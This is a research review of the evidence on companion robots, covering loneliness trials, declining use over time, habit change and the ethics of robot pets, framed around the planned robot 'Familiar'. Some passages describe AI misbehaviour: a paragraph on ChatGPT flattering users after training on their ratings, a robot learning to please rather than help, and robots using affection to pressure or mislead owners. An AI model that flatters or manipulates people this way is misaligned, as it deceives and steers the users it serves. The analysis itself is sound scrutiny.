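New York State's Office for the Aging gave ElliQ to older residents and reported "a 95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 people who had used it for at least 30 days. Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, repeat the figure in their article. The 95% is probably the share of users who said they felt less lonely, not the amount by which their loneliness fell, so it could include people who felt only slightly better.

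Either way, the figure does not show how many of them would have felt better without ElliQ. Some people join such a programme at a low point, after a death or an illness, and then recover. Some may enjoy the attention that comes with a free device and a technician's visit. The 30-day minimum also leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. A control group would go through most of the same changes, so researchers could subtract them. In Tokyo, they subtracted 0.6 points from a fall of 3.7, but the correction could be much larger in another programme.

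A broader survey of ElliQ users has similar problems. Of 278 people approached across several programmes, 173 replied, and 80 per cent of them agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. If none of the 105 who did not reply felt less lonely, the figure for all 278 would be 50 per cent. Those who replied had also used ElliQ on more days than those who did not. ElliQ asked the questions itself, and some people may have found it awkward to tell a friendly robot that it had not helped. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may be biased and call for randomised trials.

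Unlike ElliQ, the Familiar can move around and is soft to stroke, but only ElliQ can talk. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, suggests that talking robots may reduce loneliness somewhat more than talking software without a body. This is mildly encouraging for robots in general, but the meta-analysis compared only systems that could hold a conversation.

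### A bridge to other people or a substitute for them

There are two main explanations for how a robot might make someone less lonely. It could help them connect with other people, by giving them something to talk about or a reason to go out, or it could provide some of the company that people otherwise would. If robots mostly help people connect, their users should see or talk to others more. Robots that mostly substitute for human company should work well even for someone who is otherwise alone, and best for those with the least company.

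The Auckland trial supports the view that robots help people connect with each other. Residents talked about Paro more than they talked about the facility's own dog, and more of them joined those conversations. Curiosity may explain part of the difference, since Paro was new and the dog lived there. In Tokyo, an 84-year-old woman said she had introduced BOCCO emo to her friends and that it became a topic of conversation. In the ElliQ survey, 56 per cent of respondents agreed that the robot helped them connect with others.

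Measurements of people's behaviour give the bridge account less support. In Tokyo, loneliness fell among people with the robot, but they had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives both before and after the trial. Care staff in Cornwall often described residents talking more when the pets were around, but a communication scale showed no significant difference between homes with and without pets. One study in the September 2026 review, of 60 older people living alone, had a more favourable result. Over two months, both social isolation and loneliness improved in those with an AI care robot compared with those without one.

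Research on living dogs suggests that they reduce loneliness by substituting for human company. Banks and Banks (2005) found that visits from a dog reduced loneliness more when nursing-home residents had the dog to themselves than when they shared it with a group. They concluded that the dog did not work mainly by getting residents to socialise. In Cornwall, the residents who ignored the robot pets tended to prefer games and other people's company.

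*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) re-examined the Tokyo participants, including those who had waited before receiving a robot. Loneliness fell more among people who had less contact with others beforehand, as the substitute account predicts, but the analysis pooled everyone's time with the robot and had no comparison group. Individual results ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13, so the average is a poor guide to what any one person can expect.

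On balance, the evidence from older people favours the substitute account, at least for people who already have little company. This need not be a bad thing, since a robot can comfort someone at three in the morning, when nobody would visit anyway. But people, or those who look after them, may let the robot displace company they could have had. Participants in London and Osaka raised this concern about a talking robot in the September 2026 review, and Moyle and colleagues warn care homes not to use Paro to replace staff time.

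The Tokyo trial is somewhat reassuring because contact with other people did not fall on average. But the plausible range included a loss of about seven or eight contacts a month, a fifth of the total, and four weeks is a short time for a friendship to lapse. A similar result for the Familiar would also fall short of the standard Renfrew set in BBC Science Focus, that people should end up more connected to their lives, because a robot could lower someone's loneliness score without leading them to see anyone new.

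The Familiar might do more than the robots in these trials to bring its owner into contact with other people, because it is supposed to go for walks. Strangers and neighbours would probably ask about a robot bear. None of the trials tested this, and a robot that stays indoors whenever it rains will lead to fewer such meetings than a dog.

### Which future guardians the evidence covers

Renfrew says the company wants to serve the general public, but nearly all the research on robots and loneliness concerns older people. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash included only studies whose participants were all 50 or over, with an average age of at least 60. The evidence is strongest for care home residents, and the company has not announced plans to sell to that group.

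The company's intended buyers include retired people who like animals but do not want the work of a new pet, and the evidence for this group is weaker. The study of inexpensive robot cats and dogs is the most relevant, but it had no control group. The Tokyo trial had a control group, but its robot talked. Based on these two studies, it is reasonable to expect that a robot pet would make some lonely older people feel a little better for a month or two. It is less clear that a Familiar would help more than a Joy for All cat.

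People with dementia have taken part in several Paro trials, including some that measured loneliness. A Familiar might be riskier for them than Paro, a robot seal that sits in the lap, because they could trip over a Familiar as it walks around. Robot pets can also upset people. In Queensland, a few residents became angry when Paro interrupted what they were doing, when others kept handling it or when someone took it away.

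No trial here measured loneliness in healthy adults of working age. Many of them may not be lonely enough to benefit much. Someone who scores 25 on the UCLA scale can improve by five points at most, because the minimum score is 20, while the average participant in Tokyo started at about 40. For these buyers, the Familiar's value would have to come mostly from something else, such as getting them to move more.

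There is no such trial for families with children either. The studies of children described earlier were about learning and social skills, usually with robots that taught or talked. A Familiar might make a child less lonely, or the child might play with it instead of inviting a friend over, and results from women in their eighties cannot show which is more likely.

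## Whether people keep using a companion robot

Most of the loneliness trials lasted three months or less. The Familiar's maker promises a companion for years, so guardians would have to keep using it long after the novelty wore off. Crowe wonders whether AI can create a bond strong enough to keep the robot from "collecting dust in a closet", and Angle admitted to him that companion robots have had "more failures than successes".

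### How researchers measure the novelty effect

To detect a novelty effect, researchers have to follow the same households well past the first few weeks. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roombas to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months. Robots can also log their own use. In *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022) combined such logs, which can show when use fell, with older adults' accounts of living with a robot, which can help explain why.

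Surveys three months apart can show that interest in a robot has fallen, but not whether it declined steadily or dropped suddenly in the third week. Rebola and Malle (2021) used that interval in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, surveying 19 older people with a Joy for All pet three times.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a home study with families, counted an hour only if someone actively did something with the robot, such as chatting. Unprompted reminders from the robot did not count. Any study of the Familiar would need a similar rule, because the robot is supposed to seek people out. If it approached its guardian 20 times in an evening and the guardian ignored it every time, a simple activity log would still show heavy use.

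### A robot rabbit over six months

*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) is one of the most detailed home studies. It examines Karotz, a rabbit-shaped device 30 centimetres tall with movable ears and a light in its belly. Karotz responded to voice commands, read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and sometimes spoke at random to seem more alive. The researchers interviewed one person from each of 21 households up to six times between October 2012 and May 2013, then sorted what people said by topic.

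The table shows how many interviews took place at each point and what share of the experiences people described fell under three of the topics.

| Time | Interviews | Exploring what it can do | Getting used to it | Emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before arrival | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Day of arrival | 21 | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Two weeks after | 18 | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| One month after | 17 | 15% | 13% | 2% |
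| Two months after | 13 | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Six months after | 7 | 1% | 22% | 8% |

Most participants said the novelty had begun to fade after one month, and by two months it had gone. Only a third of the original group gave an interview at six months. The other 14 may not all have stopped using Karotz, but de Graaf and colleagues say that those who rejected the robot had left by the two-month interviews. One student who stayed to the end compared the robot to a toy and said "at a certain point it becomes boring".

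The growth in attachment is harder to interpret. People who disliked the robot tended to leave, which would raise the percentage even if nobody's feelings had changed. But the number of remarks about attachment also seems to have risen, from roughly seven at two months to 16 at six months, even though there were about half as many interviews at six months. This suggests that some people probably did grow fonder of the robot. The interviewers also changed their questions between stages, which could account for part of the rise.

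The same project placed 70 robots in homes and asked people why they refused or abandoned them. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to start using it, and "functionally-relevant" for them to continue. But at six months, most of the remaining interviewees said they valued Karotz's company more than its usefulness. The two findings are compatible if people keep a robot for its usefulness long enough to become attached to it.

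*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) reports that people's opinions of the robot also fell before they recovered. It links the recovery to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar. If opinions of Familiar followed the same course, reviews from its first month could be a poor guide to how people would feel after six months.

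Karotz is only a rough comparison for the Familiar. It could not move around on its own, and it did not speak Dutch, so participants had to use English or German. They also received the robot free and could keep it if they completed all interviews and questionnaires. Someone who had paid for a robot might try harder to find a use for it.

### Children, students and older people

The clearest figures on when people stop using a companion robot come from a study of Cozmo, a small toy robot made by Anki. Chiara de Jong and her colleagues lent a Cozmo to each of 321 children aged eight or nine for eight weeks. The University of Amsterdam (2022) reports that most of the children used it for the first two weeks, after which use dropped rapidly. Nearly 30 per cent used it consistently throughout. Most of the others stopped, or played with it only every few weeks.

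*Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) attributes the decline mainly to competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with Cozmo. De Jong did not think fading novelty or disappointed expectations explained it. Novelty is difficult to rule out, though, because a child may prefer other toys partly because the robot is no longer new. Early enthusiasm was also a poor predictor of lasting use. In an earlier part of the research, 82 per cent of 570 children had said they would be interested in using a Cozmo at home.

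Adults may be more persistent, especially when a robot gives them a specific programme to follow. In *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being*, researchers put the tabletop robot Jibo in students' dormitory rooms. It led seven sessions of about five minutes each, with exercises such as writing down three things that had gone well that day. Of the 42 students who signed up, 35 completed the study. The sessions were meant to be daily, so the last should have come six days after the first, but it came 12 days after on average and 45 days after in the longest case.

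A longer trial varied the robot's manner. Jeong (2022), in *Designing and Deploying Robotic Companions to Improve Human Psychological Wellbeing*, describes placing robots in 80 American homes during the pandemic. Her supervisor was Breazeal, who created Jibo and advises the company. *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being*, which apparently reports the same trial, covers 70 people over eight weeks. Some had a robot with only an assistant's skills, some had one that also coached them, and some had one that gave the same coaching in the manner of a supportive friend. People formed the best working relationship with the friendly version. This supports Angle's plan to combine companionship with encouragement, but the relationship could still fade by the end of a year.

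The 2026 study of families found that use generally fell as the novelty wore off, but families kept up the main activities more than extras such as jokes and dances. Many of the children thought they would keep doing the main activities. The detailed usage record comes from one family that the researchers considered fairly typical, so it is better evidence of how use changed than of how much it changed.

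A few robots have lasted much longer. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five older women who lived with a small talking robot, four of whom wanted to keep using it. Such a small study with no comparison group shows only that long-term use is possible. *The robot that stayed*, published in 2025, describes families four years after they received a robot that read books aloud to children. The robot's role in the family had changed, and emotional attachment had helped keep it in the home after its working life was over, though an activity log would have recorded it as abandoned.

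### What the commercial failures tested

Each of the best-known home robots relied on a different idea about what would hold people's interest.

| Robot and maker | Main appeal | US price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo, from Jibo Inc. | Talk and charm | $899 | Reached buyers in 2017. The company wound down in 2018. |
| Kuri, from Mayfield Robotics | Charm and moving around the house | $699 for early orders | Unveiled in January 2017. Mayfield stopped production in July 2018 and refunded orders. |
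| Cozmo, from Anki | Play | $180 | Went on sale in 2016. Anki closed in 2019. |
| Vector, from Anki | Play, with less need for a phone | $250 | Went on sale in 2018, months before Anki closed. |
| Astro, from Amazon | Usefulness, mainly home monitoring | $999.99 by invitation, later $1,449.99 | Introduced in 2021. Amazon shipped a few thousand. |

The evidence for IEEE Spectrum's explanation, poor long-term engagement, is strongest for Cozmo, because the study of children measured the decline directly. The evidence from Kuri is much weaker, since Mayfield cancelled it before many households had lived with one. Anki closed after a financing deal fell through. A company can run out of money even when many customers like its product, so a robot's commercial failure is only indirect evidence that its owners lost interest.

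Jibo's owners had more mixed experiences than the company's collapse suggests. In Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, one owner describes a robot that asked how he was while he made lunch, told him the weather and his commute time, and fascinated visitors. A mother interviewed by the Taipei Times (2019) had begun to find Jibo irritating after more than two years, partly because it interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband were thinking of moving it to an empty guest bedroom. Jibo's talk and charm had kept it in use for a long time in both homes, but they were losing their appeal in the second.

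Astro is a poor test of whether usefulness works better than companionship, though it is often treated as one. It could patrol a house, recognise faces and carry small items, but Amazon's own paper, *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, describes it as a home monitor that also emulates a pet-like companion. Astro sold poorly, and International Business Times' *Amazon's $1,450 Home Robot Never Really Took Off* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Amazon dropped a version for businesses less than a year after launching it in 2023. However, invitation-only sales limited how many people could buy one, and low sales reveal little about how much the buyers used it.

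Amazon is now trying again. CNBC found job listings for a "new-to-world robot product", one of which described a machine that could operate independently around a family in a changing home. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, reports that the effort centres on Fauna Robotics, a start-up Amazon bought. Fauna makes Sprout, a 3.5-foot humanoid that can walk, grip, dance and converse, and sells it to research labs for $50,000. Amazon also moved much of the Astro team onto the project. It has not disclosed what the new home robot will do, so it is too early to know whether the company has changed its mind about what keeps people interested.

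### Aibo as a partial exception

Aibo, Sony's robot dog, has the best record of any companion robot for the home. Sony introduced it in 1999 and reportedly sold more than 150,000 before discontinuing it in 2006, according to Crowe. Some Japanese owners later held funerals for Aibos that couldn't be repaired. Sony launched a new Aibo with more advanced emotional behaviour in 2018, sold more than 20,000 in Japan soon afterwards, and was still selling it several years later.

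The funerals are good evidence that some people stayed attached to a robot for a decade or more, but they don't show how many did, because owners who had put their Aibo away years earlier would not have attended. Sales of the first version were also modest, at about 21,000 a year, and Sony still ended production. The 2018 model cost $2,899 in the United States, so its buyers were probably unusually committed from the start.

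Angle expects a robot shaped like a dog to disappoint people, but Aibo, the companion robot with the most lasting following, is shaped like one. Its owners may have enjoyed it even though it fell short of a real dog, or they may have cared less about the comparison than Angle assumes. Unlike Jibo Inc. and Anki, Sony could also afford to support a small product for years.

### What owners lose when a maker closes

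Jibo relied on its maker's servers for much of what it did. When the business failed, the robot announced that the servers would be shutting down. The mother who had been ready to banish it upstairs still cared about it, even though it was being used less. She told the Taipei Times, "My heart broke," and compared it to an annoying dog that you discover you loved all along.

The same problem returned late in 2024, when Embodied, the maker of Moxie, announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children to help them practise social and emotional skills. Its conversations depended on remote servers, so parents had to prepare their children for a companion that might soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run a replacement server at home.

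A Familiar should be less vulnerable to the closure of its maker, Familiar Machines & Magic, because the company designed it to run offline. A robot already in someone's home could presumably still walk, recognise people and respond to them. The company has not said whether a guardian would need its servers to set up the robot, restore it after a fault or use an accompanying app. It has also not promised to release its software if it goes out of business.

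The first Aibo did not need Sony's servers, but its owners still needed parts and repairs. The Familiar's motors and knitted coat would also be hard to replace if the company stopped making them. A failed ear motor would only make the robot less expressive, but a failure in a leg could stop it from walking.

The battery would probably wear out first. As a rough illustration, a lithium-ion battery might lose a fifth of its capacity after 500 full charges, which would take a Familiar about 16 months at one full charge a day, or eight months at two. Some batteries last several times as long. The company has not described Familiar's battery, but a standard one that guardians could replace themselves would protect them better than a custom one sealed inside the body.

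When researchers in the 18-month study replaced one woman's robot with another that looked identical, its count of days since it was first switched on started over. She was confused, and the relationship no longer felt continuous. A new Familiar would need its predecessor's memories and preferences as well as its face. Keeping those memories only on the robot is good for privacy, but years of them could be lost if the robot broke badly and the guardian had no backup.

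### The company's plan for lasting interest

To keep people's interest from fading, Angle and Morgan Pope want to give the robot lasting goals, let the relationship change, ask the guardian to look after it, and design it so that people forgive its mistakes.

Lasting goals are the best supported of these. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that a Familiar seeks people's company to help them live better, whereas earlier social robots offered company mainly for its own sake. The studies of Karotz and of families both suggest that people keep using a robot for something they value after the entertainment fades. Such goals might have helped Cozmo, which had to compete with every other toy in the house. They might have helped Jibo less, since it already gave news, weather and commute times, which people could also get from a phone.

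People can also stop using a Familiar because they have reached the goal they bought it for. Someone who wanted to stop scrolling at midnight might succeed within two months and no longer need the robot. Or they might fail, grow tired of the nudges and switch it off. A guardian would keep using it longest if it kept finding new ways to help, or if they had grown fond of it by then.

The changing relationship addresses boredom more directly. After two months Karotz no longer surprised its owners, and a robot whose behaviour kept developing might have kept more of them interested. But Jibo also changed over time. Its owner in Zeus News describes a robot that kept learning for months and gradually began to start conversations. The Familiar's generative AI could produce far more variety, although after six months a guardian might still find 50 slightly different greetings repetitive.

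Adapting to a person could also make the robot less noticeable. If a guardian often pushes it away, it should learn to interrupt less. That would have suited the mother whose Jibo spoke during conference calls. But the robot could also end up lying quietly in a corner most evenings, which might mean that it has adapted successfully or that its guardian is starting to neglect it.

Care has the weakest support. Angle says the relationship will last partly because the guardian helps with "the things required to keep a robot operating". People often become attached to what they look after, but children could feed Cozmo and give it attention, and most stopped using it regularly within weeks. Cozmo's feeding was only a game, so real maintenance might create a stronger sense of responsibility, and adults might respond differently from eight-year-olds. Some of the company's intended buyers, though,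 are retired people who want a pet without the work. A Familiar that recharges itself will give them little to look after, while one that needs frequent cleaning and repairs may become another chore.

A forgivable design would help most when the robot makes mistakes. In the first weeks with Karotz, people often found that functions did not work properly, and an endearing robot might have kept some of them trying for longer. The framework from de Graaf and colleagues also draws on earlier research suggesting that people overlook a technology's shortcomings more readily once they are used to it, so forgiveness may matter most before then. A forgivable design would have done less for the children with Cozmo, who gradually stopped using it because they preferred to do something else.

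Mayfield cancelled Kuri before most buyers could get bored with it, so none of the four answers would have saved it. They also remain untested in the Familiar. The Familiar's maker could start by reporting how many of the first 100 households to receive one still chose to spend time with it after six months. Counting only the households that still answered surveys would leave out many of the people who had stopped using the robot.

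## Using affection to change habits

The Familiar's lasting goals are mostly changes of habit, such as less time on the phone, more walks and a regular bedtime, and Angle expects affection to bring them about. He told Koetsier that a robot that builds a relationship with someone has "more influence to encourage healthy behavior", and that the aim is to get people out into the world to connect with others. The argument has four premises:

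1. People will bond with the robot.
2. The bond will give it influence over what they do.
3. It will use that influence for routines they endorse.
4. Better routines will bring them into more contact with other people.

Each premise builds on the one before it, so doubts accumulate. If each held for 80 per cent of the guardians for whom the previous one held, the whole argument would hold for about 41 per cent of guardians (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The others might still gain something, such as company, even if the robot never changed their bedtime.

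### Bonding with a vacuum cleaner

Much of the evidence that people bond with home robots comes from the Roomba. Angle claimed in a New Scientist interview that 80 per cent of owners name theirs (discussed in Voiovich, 2014). The true share is probably much lower. In a survey of 379 owners, 23 per cent had named their Roomba, about 36 per cent had given it a gender, 12 per cent thought it had a personality, and 11 per cent talked to it.

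Enthusiasts behave differently. For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) questioned 30 owners found through an online fan forum. Eighteen felt that the robot had intentions, feelings or a character, and three listed it as a member of the family. Twenty-one had named it, according to the Sun Journal (2007). The researchers wanted people with strong ties to their robots, so the figures show how strong the attachment can be but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

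In the larger survey, 18 per cent of pet owners saw a personality in their Roomba, compared with 6 per cent of other people. That is encouraging for the company if, as Angle says, many of its keenest early adopters own pets.

People can name a robot without becoming attached to it, though. In a six-month study of nine Swiss households, only one person named the Roomba, and she seems to have done it for fun. Another participant, aged 71, worried that hers would lack attention while she was on holiday, and asked the researchers whether she should leave it with a neighbour. She appears to be the elderly woman in that study who stopped using her Roomba after about three months. Enthusiasm can also disappear. In the six-month study of 30 Atlanta households, Sung and colleagues gave people a list of 11 things to do with a Roomba, including naming it and dressing it up. One household had done ten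 of them after two weeks, but by the last visit was doing none, not even cleaning.

People should grow fonder of a furry robot that greets them at the door than of a Roomba. The premise that people will bond with the Familiar is therefore the most secure of the four, at least for the first few months and for people who like animals.

### From attachment to influence

People change their behaviour around a robot. The US National Science Foundation describes research in which Jodi Forlizzi compared households that used a Roomba with households that used a stick vacuum of similar cleaning ability. Only the Roomba changed people's routines, and Forlizzi thought this was likely because it could act by itself. One father told Sung and colleagues that his children had begun putting their toys away before bed because they knew the Roomba would clean early in the morning.

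These families may have tidied up because clutter jams a Roomba, regardless of how they felt about the robot. The Familiar gives its guardian no such practical reason to change habits, since nothing in the home stops working if the guardian ignores it. The effect may also be short-lived. In the Swiss study, children collected crumbs for the Roomba at first, but no one started cleaning regularly because of it. Participants' average rating of its impact on the household fell from 4.2 out of 7 after the first use to 2.8 after six months.

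*Robots at Home* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2008) is still the best test of whether a relationship with a robot changes habits. It studied 45 people who were trying to lose weight. A third received Autom, a small countertop robot that moved its head and eyes and talked them through a daily check-in of about five minutes. Another third received a computer with the same software and touch screen, and the rest received a paper log. The study lasted four weeks, with an optional two more.

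| Group | Average length of use | Body weight lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 50.6 days | 2.2% |
| Computer | 36.2 days | 2.0% |
| Paper log | 26.7 days | 2.4% |

According to the paper's summary, people kept records for nearly twice as long with the robot as with the other methods. That is true for the paper log (1.9 times as long), but the robot's advantage over the computer was smaller (1.4 times). The comparison appears to cover only 33 of the 45 participants. The robot group's average also ran past the six weeks, so it may have depended partly on when researchers collected the equipment.

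Weight loss was about the same in all three groups. For someone who weighed 90 kilograms, the average losses would be 1.8 to 2.2 kilograms. One person in the robot group gained 10 pounds. Without that person, the group's average loss rises to 3.2 per cent, but the difference is still not significant. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because anyone who joins such a study tends to lose weight, and they expected longer use to help only much later. They may be right, but the trial was too short to tell.

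People also felt much closer to the robot. On a scale from 0 to 600, where 0 meant the strongest agreement with statements about trust and shared goals, the robot group averaged 68 and the computer group 234. This fits Angle's theory that a relationship helps people persist. However, the computer neither spoke nor had eyes, so much of the difference may have come from Autom's voice, which the Familiar lacks.

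Later trials have similar limits. Matarić, the company's adviser, tested a robot that led older people through seated arm exercises. *A Socially Assistive Robot Exercise Coach for the Elderly* (2013), which she wrote with Juan Fasola, reports that people preferred the physical robot to a version of it on a screen. That preference, recorded over a few sessions, doesn't show how much they moved for the rest of the year. *Social robots as treatment agents* (Robinson, Connolly and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot trial in which a small humanoid talked with 26 adults about cutting down on unhealthy snacks. Participants reported snacking less afterwards. Both robots gave spoken instructions or advice, and people had agreed to a particular programme before they started.

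Angle's favourite example of a habit the robot could change is phone use, which cheap software can also reduce. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some of whom received a tool for setting their own daily limits on apps. The tool cut their use of Facebook, Instagram and four other popular apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. The Familiar would have to do better to justify its cost as a way to reduce scrolling. A trial could give half its volunteers a Familiar and the other half an app-limit tool, then compare their phone logs after six months.

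Some people will probably go for a walk because a robot they are fond of prompts them to. Results with Autom suggest that fondness can also keep people in a programme longer. But no trial described here shows that affection for a silent robot changes a habit permanently.

### Who chooses the routine

Angle told IEEE Spectrum that the robot "helps you figure out an idealized routine" and then plays a positive role in it. "Helps" implies that the guardian has the final say. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein similarly argue that steering people's choices, without forbidding any options, should leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

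Someone who wants to keep scrolling at midnight often wishes at noon the next day that they had gone to bed. The experiment on phone limits suggests that many people would favour the noon judgement, since they used a tool that restricted them later. A robot that enforced that judgement at midnight would be doing what its guardian wanted overall.

Familiar learns from people's reactions, which makes it hard for the robot to tell whether a nudge helped. A guardian may well respond to a good nudge at midnight by pushing the robot away, and if they feel grateful the next day, they have no reason to show it to the robot. A system that learned only from immediate reactions would gradually drop its most useful interruptions and keep the cuddles, making it a better pet but less effective at changing habits.

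Chatbots have already had this problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. One likely cause was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favored answers that pleased users at the time.

The robot could also persist with a goal that doesn't suit its guardian. Suppose it aims to have the guardian asleep by 11, but the guardian works late and enjoys a quiet hour afterwards. If the robot treats every push from the guardian as the resistance a coach should expect, it will never learn that the goal was wrong. A push can mean "not now", "not like that" or "stop trying to change this", and each calls for a different response.

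Autom dealt with this by asking its user two of eight questions about trust and shared goals each day and comparing the latest four days of answers with the previous four. If the answers had become noticeably worse, it switched to language meant to repair the relationship. A Familiar cannot ask such questions aloud, but an accompanying app could ask the guardian two or three of them once a week, at a calm moment. The app could also list the robot's current goals and let the guardian delete one.

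A simpler remedy is for the guardian to tell the robot, "Stop sending me to bed," since it can understand speech. The company does not want perfect obedience, but the robot should obey an instruction to drop a goal. It is charming when a robot playfully ignores a call to come to the kitchen, but whether it manages someone's sleep is that person's decision.

### A teenager, a couple and a person with dementia

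These problems get harder when the person who wants the routine is not the person who has to follow it.

The company intends adults to buy the Familiar for themselves and their families, and Angle told Koetsier that it could offer children alternatives to screen time. Suppose the parents of a 15-year-old buy one and want less phone use, but the teenager uses the phone to keep up with friends. If the robot follows the parents' wishes, it uses the teenager's affection to enforce a rule the teenager never accepted. If it adapts to the teenager's reactions, it will soon stop discouraging phone use. A teenager can see an ordinary phone limit and argue with the parents about it, but arguing with a robot animal that looks disappointed is much harder. The parents should probably set any such rule openly themselves and leave the robot to suggest things the teenager might like, such as a walk.

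If one partner in a couple wants to be asleep by 11 and the other likes to watch films until one, the robot will get opposite reactions to the same behaviour. If it simply adds them up, it will favour the person who is at home more. Someone who works from home might give it 30 reactions a day and a partner who commutes only five, so the first person's preferences would count six times as much. Separate goals for each person would be fairer, provided the robot can tell them apart in a dark room. They would not help with shared decisions, such as when to turn off the television, and the robot should leave those to the couple.

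The risks are different for a person with dementia who believes the robot is alive. A relative or carer will usually have chosen the routine. Parts of it, such as a greeting at mealtimes, may be harmless and welcome. But the Familiar's standard suggestion, a walk outside, could be dangerous for someone who gets lost, especially at night. The person might also refuse to leave the robot for a medical appointment, or grieve if it broke. A carer would need to be able to turn off particular behaviours, not just the whole robot. If possible, the family should ask the person what they want while they can still say.

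### From a better routine to other people

Salon quotes Angle telling The Verge that a robot that gets you "up and out of your room and walking around" is a real way to address isolation. Walking is good for people in any case, but it reduces isolation only if they meet someone.

In *The facilitation of social interactions by domestic dogs* (2004), Deborah Wells describes how 1,800 passers-by responded to a woman who was alone or had one of three dogs, a teddy bear or a potted plant with her. Fewer people ignored her when she had a dog. The Familiar is somewhere between a dog and a teddy bear. It moves and reacts, and its novelty would probably start conversations at first. Neighbours might pay it less attention once they were used to it, and some people would avoid a walking robot with cameras.

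Some of the routines Angle describes could bring people together at home. A robot that calls a family to dinner would put them in the same room, which leads to human contact more directly than a solitary walk does. This would not help a guardian who lives alone, and most of the other routines, such as going to bed earlier, have little to do with company.

A guardian might also turn down an invitation to go out so they can stay in with the robot. It is warm and acts pleased to see them, and unlike a friend it never needs anything difficult. This outcome is realistic, since the research on older people and loneliness gave some support to the idea that robots substitute for company. The robot's character could encourage it, because Angle told IEEE Spectrum that a Familiar "wants attention" and also wants its guardian to be active. When those two wishes conflict, the robot ought to favour the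 guardian going out. It could settle down contentedly when the guardian puts on a coat, for example.

The step from routines to relationships is the weakest of the four, because no study described here has tracked whether people who change a routine after a robot's nudge then spend more time with others.

### Time with the robot or connection to life

That gap matters because the founders would judge the robot differently. Angle would look at whether people spend time with the robot and pet it, which tests the bond, while Renfrew would look at whether people end up more connected to their lives, which tests the final result. The table applies both measures to four invented guardians after six months.

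| Guardian | Time with the robot | Evenings with other people | Angle's measure | Renfrew's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks it every day and has met the neighbours | 2 hours a day | Up from 1 to 3 a week | Success | Success |
| Stays in with it | 4 hours a day | Down from 3 to 1 a week | Success | Failure |
| Has broken the phone habit and now ignores the robot | 5 minutes a day | Up from 1 to 3 a week | Failure | Success |
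| Has put it in a closet | None | Still 1 a week | Failure | Failure |

The guardian who now ignores the robot is the most revealing case. No longer being needed is the ideal outcome for a coach, but it looks like a lost customer for a company that promises a relationship that deepens over years.

The company can use both measures to guide the design if it treats affection as a means and connection as the end. Time with the robot would then be an early check, because a robot that people avoid in the first month cannot influence them. Beyond some moderate amount, more time should not count as an improvement, and a steep rise should prompt concern.

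The robot can count minutes of stroking by itself, but a guardian's connection to life is far harder to measure because most of it happens where the robot is not, such as at work or at a friend's house. Companies tend to improve what they can count, and a learning system does so even more reliably because it has no other information. Unlike the robot, the Apple Watch in Renfrew's comparison goes everywhere with its wearer and counts steps whether or not the wearer looks at it.

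The company could protect itself by never training the robot to increase the time people spend with it. It could judge each software update by asking a sample of guardians how often they had seen friends and how well they had slept. Renfrew told BBC Science Focus that there is "no business model that profits from your time and engagement". This removes the motive that drives apps funded by advertising, but the company still needs guardians to adore their robot so that they will recommend it to others.

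### Whether the comfort depends on a delusion

Some critics object to robot pets even when they make people happy. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic case in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), soon after Sony launched Aibo. He argued that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves about what it is. He thought it sentimental to feel loved by something that cannot love, and a breach of a weak duty to see the world accurately. He concluded that companies act wrongly when they design robots to encourage the delusion.

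Russell Blackford replied in *Robots and reality* (2012) that people indulge in minor sentimentality all the time, and that a commitment to truth allows harmless exceptions. Raffaele Rodogno went further in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016), comparing feelings about robot pets to feelings about fictional characters. A reader can weep over a character's death without believing that anyone has died. In his view, people knowingly play along, so nobody is deceived.

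The Roomba research supports Rodogno's view of many owners. One man told Sung and colleagues that his robots had different personalities, one "crazy" and another "refined", although he knew they ran much the same software. The healthy adults whose pain eased when they touched Paro presumably also knew it was a machine. If people can benefit without a false belief, Sparrow's central premise does not hold for them.

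It may still be right about others. A person with dementia who thinks the robot is alive is not pretending, and neither is a small child. Even a clear-headed adult who starts out pretending may half-believe it after two years of daily greetings. Comfort could outweigh the deception in some of these cases, particularly for someone in distress whom nothing else soothes, but the robot would still be deceiving them.

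The company's film blurs this distinction when its narrator tells viewers, "You care for it, and it cares for you." Only the first half is literally true, as far as anyone knows. A company that relied on people's willingness to play along would lose very little by saying that the robot behaves as if it cares.

### Dangerously cute

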